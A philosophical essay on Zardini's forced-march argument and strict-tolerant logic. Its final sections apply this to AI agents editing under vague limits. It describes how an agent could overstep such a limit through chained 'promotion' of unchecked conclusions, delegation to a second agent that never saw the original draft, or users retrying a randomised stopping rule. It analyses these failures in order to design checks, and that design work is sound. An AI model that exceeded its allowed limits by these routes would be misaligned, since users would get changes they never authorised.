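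A supporter of ST could also accept both premises but block the chain of inferences, since each stage of Zardini's argument uses the result of the previous stage as a premise. Zardini remarks in a footnote that he would use his own tolerant logics against the argument if he believed in borderline cases of the kind it assumes. To do the same in ST, someone would have to allow sentences with "definitely" to be tolerantly but not strictly true, which neither of the operators above allows. If a logician describes these sentences with another classical model, critics can ask about the last case with the highest status in that model.

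### The forced march

The worry about speakers arises however "definitely" is defined. Zardini imagines a woman, Vicky, looking at 1,000 colour patches that run from clear red to clear orange, each indistinguishable by eye from the next. In what philosophers call a forced march, someone points to each patch in order and asks, "Is this patch red?" Vicky says "yes" to patch 1 and has no grounds for saying "yes" to patch 1,000, so there is a first patch, say patch 401, at which she gives some other answer.

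Zardini asks whether she can get to the end without judging anything she lacks grounds for. He requires her to give the most informative answer she has grounds for, to keep that answer as long as she has grounds for it, and to form no groundless beliefs.

If Vicky says "yes" to patch 400 and "no" to patch 401, she treats them differently although she can see no difference between them. She might reply that she has grounds for each answer but not for both together. In a lottery, someone can have good reason to think each ticket will lose without having reason to think they all will. Zardini answers that small risks of error add up over a thousand tickets, but Vicky has only two judgements to combine. If there are 200 equally reasonable places for the line, the chance that it falls between patches 400 and 401 is one in 200. Even if she has grounds for each answer taken alone, she has none for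 drawing the line there rather than between patches 401 and 402.

Suppose instead that Vicky says "I don't know" about patch 401. This is consistent with patches 400 and 401 both being red, so she has not drawn a line in the colours. But she was supposed to keep saying "yes" for as long as she had grounds to. By stopping, she implies that she has grounds for calling patch 400 red and none for calling patch 401 red, and she can't detect that difference either. Unlike the earlier argument, this one assumes that Vicky needs grounds for believing that she is following the rules, as well as needing to follow them. Philosophers who think that people can know something without knowing that they know it may reject this assumption. Zardini replies that someone who makes a judgement should be able to defend it when challenged.

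### Stopping early and refusing to answer

Zardini attributes a more cautious strategy to the Stoics, who recommended giving up "yes" well before the difficult cases. For instance, Vicky could say "yes" up to patch 350, "it's either red or borderline red" from patch 351, "it's either orange or borderline red" from patch 501, and "no" from patch 651. She no longer has to keep each answer as long as she can, so at patch 351 she needs to believe only that it is safe to change her answer there.

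However, "safe place to change" is vague too. If Vicky asks whether each patch is safe, she has to start calling patches safe somewhere. To be cautious, she should wait until she is well inside the range she has grounds to call safe, and this inner range needs its own margin. Each range is smaller than the last, so after finitely many rounds no patches are left. Zardini concludes that the strategy cannot work in general.

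The regress is less convincing than the argument about patches 400 and 401. Vicky can have excellent grounds for thinking that patch 351 is safe without having settled which other patches are. She has a problem only if she must also answer that question for every patch, then the next question, and so on. Zardini would say that an honest inquirer cannot dismiss such questions once they arise, but that is a very high standard for deciding when to change an answer.

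Zardini makes the same complaint about refusing to go on. If Vicky shrugs from some patch onwards, the questioner can ask why she began there rather than one patch earlier. She could refuse from the start, but then she would not even acknowledge that patch 1 is red, which he calls "a parody of inquiry".

### A change of answer without a boundary

Vicky's last "yes" marks a boundary in her answers, but does not by itself show that "red" has one. It would also mark the last red patch if she said "yes" to all the red patches and no others. Zardini denies that red has a sharp boundary, so he concludes that anyone who gives a clear "yes" or a clear alternative to every patch must make a mistake or miss something. A speaker who knew exactly which patches were red would therefore have to give an unclear answer at some point.

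Zardini discusses Mark Sainsbury's example of a paint shop, which shows how an action can be reasonable without revealing a boundary. The owner has one shelf marked "red" and another marked "yellow", and must put every paint on one of them. Two paints that look the same end up on different shelves. Zardini agrees that she has good reason to arrange the shop this way, but does not accept that she therefore has good reason to judge that one paint is red and the other yellow.

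Some philosophers hold that the meaning of "red" shifts as Vicky changes her answer, so that patches 400 and 401 are on the same side of the line at any one time. Zardini objects that this would get her through the series only by changing the question she is answering, and that the view doesn't explain why the same problem arises with precise words. Suppose Vicky looks at 1,000 trees that range from 25 feet down to 15 feet, each indistinguishable in height from the next, and must say whether each is at least 20 feet tall. "At least 20 feet tall" has a sharp boundary, but she still has no grounds for changing her answer at one tree rather than the next. Zardini infers that the forced march is not a special paradox of vagueness, and that a theory of vagueness need not solve it. The example supports him, but the two cases differ in that Vicky might by luck change her answer at exactly the right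 tree, whereas on the naive theory there is no right patch.

In the row of 501 people, persons 181 to 220 are borderline. In ST, someone who asserts only tolerantly can therefore switch from "tall" to "not tall" at any of 41 places, from just after person 180 to just after person 220, and everything she says will meet the tolerant standard. Her switch does not show that the two neighbours strictly differ. But the questioner can ask her to say "yes" only where "tall" is strictly true. She should then stop after person 180, although nothing she can see picks out that person, and the sorites returns for "strictly tall".

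### Zardini's solution

Zardini rejects a solution that his tolerant logics seem to offer Vicky. She might call patch 400 red only because patch 399 is red and neighbouring patches do not differ in that way. Having relied on this inference once, she is not committed to relying on it again for patch 401. She can therefore change her answer at patch 401 and still accept that if patch 400 is red, so is patch 401. The problem is that she still treats patch 400 as one she has grounds to call red and patch 401 as one she does not, and she has no more reason to do this at patch 401 than at patch 402.

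He concludes that nobody can judge every patch and keep her intellectual integrity. Vicky can keep hers only if some of the questions never occur to her, for example because something distracts her or she falls asleep. She can't plan this, since she would need a reason to start ignoring the questions at one patch rather than another. He compares her to John, who considers the sentence "John does not believe this sentence". If John believes it, it is false, and if he does not, it is true. Once he thinks about it, no attitude is satisfactory, so he is better off if he forgets the question.

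From this, Zardini recovers a modest notion of a borderline case, as one in the middle of the series that a person leaves out of consideration on a particular occasion. Such a case has no special status, and someone else may decide it without making a mistake. There is often a plain fact about which questions a person considered, so the set of borderline cases on a given occasion can have sharp boundaries even though "red" does not. This also lets him reply to his own higher-order paradox, because he no longer has to accept "no jumps" at every level.

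The proposal does not fit well with someone who looks hard at patch 500, thinks about nothing else, and still hesitates. Many philosophers describe the experience of a borderline case this way. The proposal also does not help people whose job requires a verdict on every case.

### Whether direction matters

If people changed their answer at a boundary in the meaning of a word, we would expect them to change at the same place whichever side they started from. Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, tested this in two studies. Participants categorized coloured squares from the borders between green and blue and between yellow and orange. The researchers were mainly looking for hysteresis, in which people who see the squares in order hold on to the category they started with. Someone moving from green towards blue would then still say "green"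 for some squares that someone moving from blue towards green would call "blue".

They found the opposite effect, which they call enhanced contrast. Participants tended to give up their starting category sooner, so they were more likely to call a square in the middle blue if they had started from green, and green if they had started from blue. The effect appeared both when participants compared two colour names and when they answered "yes" or "no".

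*Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* draws on an experiment by Diana Raffman in which ordinary speakers showed both hysteresis and enhanced contrast. The size and even the direction of the effect may therefore depend on the task. Either effect counts against the simple idea that people judge the squares by a fixed line. An epistemicist can still say that there is a fixed line and that the order of the squares biases people's guesses about where it is.

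The strict and tolerant standards can describe both effects. People who keep their starting answer as long as it is tolerantly true will show hysteresis, and people who keep it only while it is strictly true will show enhanced contrast. In the row of 501 people, someone in the second group would call persons 181 to 220 "not tall" on the way down and "tall" on the way up. This is a natural way to understand the results, but they do not confirm it, because it would have fit the opposite finding equally well. The strongest meaning hypothesis does not predict the effect by itself either, since neither "tall" nor "not tall" is strictly true in the borderline region, in either direction.

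*Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* takes the order effects to suggest that colours, if they are the properties that ordinary colour words name, cannot be physical or otherwise objective. The reason given is that people's verdicts change with the order while the squares and the lighting stay the same. The conclusion follows only if the conflicting verdicts are all correct. On the strict-tolerant account they can be, at least tolerantly, but the account explains this by an overlap between the tolerant uses of two words, which is compatible with the squares having objective colours.

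## Whether an AI could permit small steps but not their sum

An AI agent, which carries out a task by taking one action after another, can face its own forced march if its instructions contain a vague limit. Unlike a speaker's answers, the agent's steps change files or spend money. An agent that reasoned in strict-tolerant logic (ST) might freely make small changes without ever concluding that a large one is allowed.

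A limited search found no work that applies a nontransitive logic to permissions or to artificial agents, so the analysis below appears to be original and is untested. The closest work uses other methods. For instance, *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) handles obligations and permissions with default rules, which apply unless something blocks them.

### A vague limit and a sharp one

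Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, says that Claude should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would go too far. "Radical" and "substantive" are both vague. Rewording one clause is not a radical change, and rewording one more never seems to make it one, but several hundred such edits can add up to a radical change.

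State 1 is the user's draft, and each later state is the draft after one more small edit. State 10 makes a different argument in different words. A real row would be much longer. "P" means "within the limit", and the states have the same values as the ten cases used so far. States 1 to 4 are strictly within the limit, states 5 and 6 are borderline, and states 7 to 10 are not even tolerantly within it. If forced to draw a line, the user would draw it after state 5. Two states are similar if the difference between them is too small to matter for the limit. Edit length is a poor guide to this, because inserting "not" can reverse an essay's thesis.

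Other limits on agents are sharp. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that one example in the revision is an agent that books a business trip to London. The agent first proposes precise terms, including a budget of at most $4,000 and 24 hours to finish, and it must never exceed them, even if doing so would benefit the user. The budget creates no sorites, because a single cent can take the total over $4,000.

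In another example Clubic describes, the user authorises ChatGPT to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. This limit is equally sharp, but it applies to each invoice, and ten invoices of $4,900 come to $49,000. A sharp limit therefore controls the total only if it applies to the total.

Developers can't replace every vague limit with a number, and they may not want to. Anthropic grants that clear rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but it generally prefers good judgment because rules often fail in unforeseen situations. It reserves a few absolute prohibitions for the most serious cases, partly so that incremental pressure cannot weaken them. A vague limit is probably the best available for editing an essay.

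### Three separate claims

The idea that an agent could permit small steps but not their sum might mean any of three things:

- Every small step is permissible.
- No argument shows that the sum is permissible.
- The sum never happens.

ST supports the claim about single steps in the sense that, for every pair of neighbouring states, "this state is within the limit" entails "the next state is within the limit". The inference guarantees something about the next draft only if the current draft is strictly within the limit and the edit is small. The claim can't mean that every small edit leaves the draft within the limit, because the edit from state 6 to state 7 does not.

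Whether an agent can validly argue from small steps to their sum depends on its premises. If its only premises are "state 1 is within the limit" and the facts about which states are similar, it cannot validly conclude in ST that state 10 is within the limit. But if a developer adds "A small edit never takes a draft over the limit" to the agent's instructions, and the agent treats all its instructions as strictly true, then tolerance is also a premise and the argument is valid. The argument is still unsound, but the agent cannot tell this from the argument's form.

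An agent that uses ST should therefore have tolerance as a rule of inference rather than as an instruction. Zardini's tolerant logics would suit such an instruction better, since the sorites argument is invalid in them even with tolerance as a premise. In either logic, the agent can still permit the sum on the basis of a new premise. For example, if the user reads state 10 and likes it, her approval is a good argument for it.

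No logic of this kind supports the claim that the small steps never add up. Edits accumulate in the file whether or not the agent can chain its inferences, so after nine edits the draft is in state 10 even if the agent has never concluded that state 10 is within the limit. ST does not show that state 10 is prohibited either, since "state 1 is within the limit" and the similarities do not entail that state 10 is outside it.

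To get a prohibition, the developer has to add a policy, such as allowing the agent to enter a state only if a valid argument shows that the state is at least tolerantly within the limit. The developer could just as easily write the reverse policy. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) formalizes norms so that something is permissible if the system cannot infer its negation. If an agent followed this policy and knew only that state 1 was within the limit, it could infer nothing against state 10 and would count it as permissible. With the same information and logic, an agent following the first policy would stop early. The choice of policy affects the agent's behaviour more than the choice between ST and classical logic.

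A policy also has no effect on an agent that does not follow it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

### Three rules for the editing agent

Suppose that the agent does follow the cautious policy. How far it gets still depends on what it may use as a premise. Here are three possible rules:

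| Rule | Permitted premises about the limit | Last state reached | Status of that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | only "state 1 is within the limit" | 3 | strictly within the limit |
| Check and step | any state that passes a strict check | 5 | tolerantly but not strictly within the limit |
| Promotion | any earlier conclusion | 10 | not even tolerantly within the limit |

Under the certificate rule, the agent must argue only from the guarantee that the user's own draft is strictly within the limit. In the 2012 version of ST, two tolerance steps are always valid together but three are not, so the agent stops at state 3. It stops there even though state 4 is also strictly within the limit, because the argument doesn't consider where the user would draw her line.

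In the three-valued version, the agent would stop at state 2, because that version lets people rely on tolerance "once but not more than once", as Cobreros and colleagues put it. The certificate rule is very safe but nearly useless, since an agent that must edit a ten-page essay would have to stop after rewording two clauses.

The check-and-step rule lets the agent gather new premises. Before each edit, the agent compares the current draft with the user's original and checks whether the draft is strictly within the limit. If it is, the agent makes one more edit; otherwise it stops. States 1 to 4 pass, so the agent continues until it reaches state 5, which fails.

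Under this rule, the agent edits a draft only after that draft has passed the check. If the check is right and the edit is small, then by one tolerance step the new draft is at least tolerantly within the limit. So wherever the agent stops, and whatever numbers we use in the example, the user has a draft she could reasonably accept as an improvement in flow.

The promotion rule is the one that fails. The agent infers from state 1 that state 2 is within the limit and records this as an established fact. It then uses that record to infer the same about state 3, and so on until it reaches state 10 after nine inferences. Each inference is valid, but the fault is in the premises, because the agent treats conclusions it has established only tolerantly as if they had passed a strict check.

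In the row of ten, this does no visible damage at first. States 2, 3 and 4 are strictly within the limit, even though the agent has not shown that they are. The first premise that is not strictly true is "state 5 is within the limit". The step from it leads to state 6, which is still tolerantly acceptable, but the next step, to state 7, leaves the permitted range. Up to state 5, the promoting agent makes the same edits as the agent that checks, so a developer who tested both on short tasks would see no difference.

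An agent can also slip into promotion while it appears to be checking its work. If it compares each draft with the previous draft instead of the original, it will find a tiny difference every time and never stop. Anthropic warns more broadly that a series of plausible-looking steps can lead to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on, and that acting on it may be more consequential than discussing it. In many such cases one of the steps is wrong, but promotion is harder to spot because every step can be valid.

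Delegation creates another way past the limit. Suppose an agent stops at state 5 and hands the draft to a second agent with the instruction "Improve the flow of this essay." The second agent never saw the original, so it takes state 5 as its starting point and assumes that this draft is strictly within the limit. Even under the timid certificate rule, it may make two more edits, which takes the essay to state 7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the revised document tells OpenAI's models not to get round restrictions through delegation or indirect action. For vague limits, this means that the first agent has to pass on the original draft, or at least a record of how far the current one has moved from it.

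### When the check makes mistakes

The check-and-step rule requires someone or something to judge whether a draft is strictly within the limit. This question is itself vague, and states 4 and 5 differ as little as any other neighboring pair in the row, but the check does not have to be perfect.

Suppose the check wrongly passes state 5, so the agent makes another edit and reaches state 6. If the check correctly fails state 6, the agent stops with a draft that is still tolerantly within the limit. If it wrongly passes state 6 too, the agent goes on to state 7, which is outside the limit on every standard. Wrongly failing a state only makes the agent less useful. If the check wrongly fails state 3, for example, the agent stops two edits earlier than necessary.

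The rule therefore still works after any single mistake, but it fails if the check wrongly passes both borderline states. If the check wrongly passed each one time in ten, and the mistakes were independent, it would pass both about one time in a hundred. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because states 5 and 6 are almost the same draft. Whatever causes a mistake on one will probably cause a mistake on the other.

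Smaller steps help if states several steps apart still count as similar. If the 501 people in the earlier row were 501 drafts, and drafts up to 20 edits apart counted as similar, drafts 1 to 180 would be strictly within the limit and drafts 181 to 220 would be borderline. If the check worked correctly, the agent would stop at draft 181, and it would leave the permitted range only after the check made 40 mistakes in a row. But a check that confused "tolerantly within the limit" with "strictly within the limit" would make all 40 mistakes.

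Since two steps are always valid in the 2012 version of ST, the agent could also make two edits after each successful check. In the row of ten, it would check states 1, 3 and 5 and stop at 5. This roughly halves the number of checks but leaves no margin for error, because a single mistake about state 5 would take the agent to state 7.

A developer who is unsure where the borderline drafts begin can make the check stricter than necessary. A check is good enough if it passes every state from state 1 up to some state no later than state 5, and fails the next one. This is the Stoics' strategy of stopping early. It suits an agent better than a speaker in a forced march, because nobody asks the agent which other stopping places are safe.

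### A threshold with a margin

A programmer might object that the check-and-step rule is just a threshold with a safety margin. In the row of ten, the agent behaves exactly like a program that continues while the state's number is 4 or less and then stops. That program uses only classical logic. The strict standard sets the threshold, and the borderline states are the margin.

The complaint is correct about behaviour. Someone watching the two systems edit an essay could not tell which one used ST. The guarantee about the final draft does not need a nontransitive logic either. Cobreros and colleagues define strict and tolerant truth in classical terms, so a classical logician can prove that any state similar to a strictly permissible one is tolerantly permissible.

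What ST still adds is a record of which standard each claim meets. A plain threshold program might leave the entry "state 5: within limit" in its log. An agent that used ST would record something closer to the tagged sentences in a tableau:

| State | Standard met | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | strict | passed the check |
| 5 | tolerant | one small edit from state 4 |

The difference matters when someone else uses the log. An agent that takes over the next day can see that it must not treat state 5 as a fresh starting point. A human reviewer can see that nobody has confirmed the final draft and that it might be worth checking. If the entry only said "within limit", a reader could make the same promotion that took the second agent to state 7.

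A programmer could get most of this from a simpler device, such as a counter of the agent's edits since the last successful check. A count of zero would mark a strict claim and a count of one a tolerant claim. This is close to the logics that count how often an argument uses the tolerance premise. ST therefore has little practical advantage over such a counter. It mostly helps by explaining why unchecked edits are the right thing to count, since it shows that one unchecked step from a strictly acceptable state is always safe and that an unlimited number is not.

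### Why a fixed rule has a sharp stopping place

No deterministic rule can make an agent slow down or lose confidence near the limit without stopping it at a particular edit, even if the agent uses a logic of vagueness. A rule is deterministic if the agent always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose such an agent starts in state 1, moves to the next state with each edit, makes at least one edit, and halts before state 10. Then there is a particular state, from 2 to 9, in which it always halts.

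1. The agent visits an unbroken run of states from 1 up to some last state, *k*.
2. It makes at least one edit, so *k* is at least 2. It halts before the end, so *k* is at most 9.
3. It therefore moves on from state *k* − 1 and does not move on from state *k*, although these two states are similar.
4. Since the rule is deterministic, the agent will stop at *k* every time it starts from the same draft under the same conditions.

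The proof uses no premise about the limit or the agent's reasons. It applies to agents with or without memory, whether they reason in ST, in one of Zardini's logics or by degrees of truth. Supporters of nontransitive logics have no reason to resist it, because "the agent made another edit" is a precise statement, and they agree that people can freely chain inferences about precise matters.

The stopping place need not mark a boundary in what "substantive edit" means, just as a speaker's last "yes" need not mark one. Any place within the range of acceptable states will do, so the developer can choose one for other reasons. Anthropic points out that incomplete actions can do more harm than finishing or never starting, and compares this to a surgeon who should decline an operation beforehand rather than abandon it partway through. An agent that stops after a fixed number of edits might leave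 the first half of an essay polished and the second half untouched, so it would be better to stop at the end of a section, if one falls within the range.

Better still, an agent that can plan its edits in advance can judge the planned final draft as a whole. If the plan ends in state 10, the agent can compare that state directly with the original and see that it goes too far, without reasoning from one small edit to the next. This works well for an essay but less well for long tasks where the agent can't foresee the results of its early steps.

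The agent can also stop and ask the user. If she reads the draft in state 5 and says it is what she wanted, the agent has new grounds for a strict premise, and continuing from there is not promotion. But she has to compare the draft with her original, because if the agent shows her only the latest edit each time, she may approve nine small changes that add up to an essay she would have rejected. Her approval is enough only because the limit exists for her sake, and it would not be enough if the limit protected other people.

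### Leaving the stopping place to chance

The proof assumes that the rule is deterministic, so a developer might try chance. Suppose that the agent moves on from state 1 with probability 0.9, from state 2 with probability 0.8, and so on down to 0.1 at state 9. It now treats neighbouring states almost alike, and nobody can say in advance where it will stop. To find the probability that it reaches a given state, we multiply the probabilities of all the moves before that state. For state 7 this is

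0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.06.

The full results are:

| State | Chance of reaching it | Chance of stopping there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 18% |
| 3 | 72% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 50.4% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 15.1% |
| 6 | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| 7 | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| 8 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 9 | 0.36% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.036% | 0.036% |

This rule does worse than the check-and-step rule because it sometimes stops too early and sometimes goes too far. It stops before state 4 about half the time, although state 4 is strictly within the limit, and it leaves the permitted range about 6% of the time. Its average final state is about 3.7, whereas the check-and-step rule always reaches 5 if the check is accurate.

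Making neighbouring drafts even more alike does not help. With 501 drafts and probabilities of continuing that fall evenly from just under 1 to just above 0, neighbouring probabilities differ by only about 0.002. But the small chances of stopping add up, and the agent stops on average after about 27 of the 500 possible edits. The developer could keep the probability at 1 for longer and lower it only among the borderline drafts. But there would then be a first draft at which the agent might stop, right after one at which it certainly would not.

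Making the agent's choices random can't remove the sharp line without also allowing the agent to go too far. The probability of reaching state 7 is the product of the probabilities of moving on from each of states 1 to 6. If the agent is never to reach state 7, this product must be 0, so at least one of the six probabilities must be 0. The agent sometimes reaches the first state whose probability is 0 but never moves on from it, so the sharp line is there. If all six probabilities are above 0, the agent will sometimes go over the limit.

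A small probability is also less reassuring when many people use the system. Anthropic mentions, as a reason for caution, that Claude's errors can compound or repeat across conversations. In 10,000 runs of the random rule, about 600 would reach state 7 and three or four would reach state 10. A user who wanted to push the agent past its limit could keep trying. If she started each run from the original draft, 12 attempts would give her a better than even chance of reaching state 7. If she started each run from the previous run's draft, that would be promotion again, because the agent would treat that draft as state 1 and start over with a probability of 0.9.
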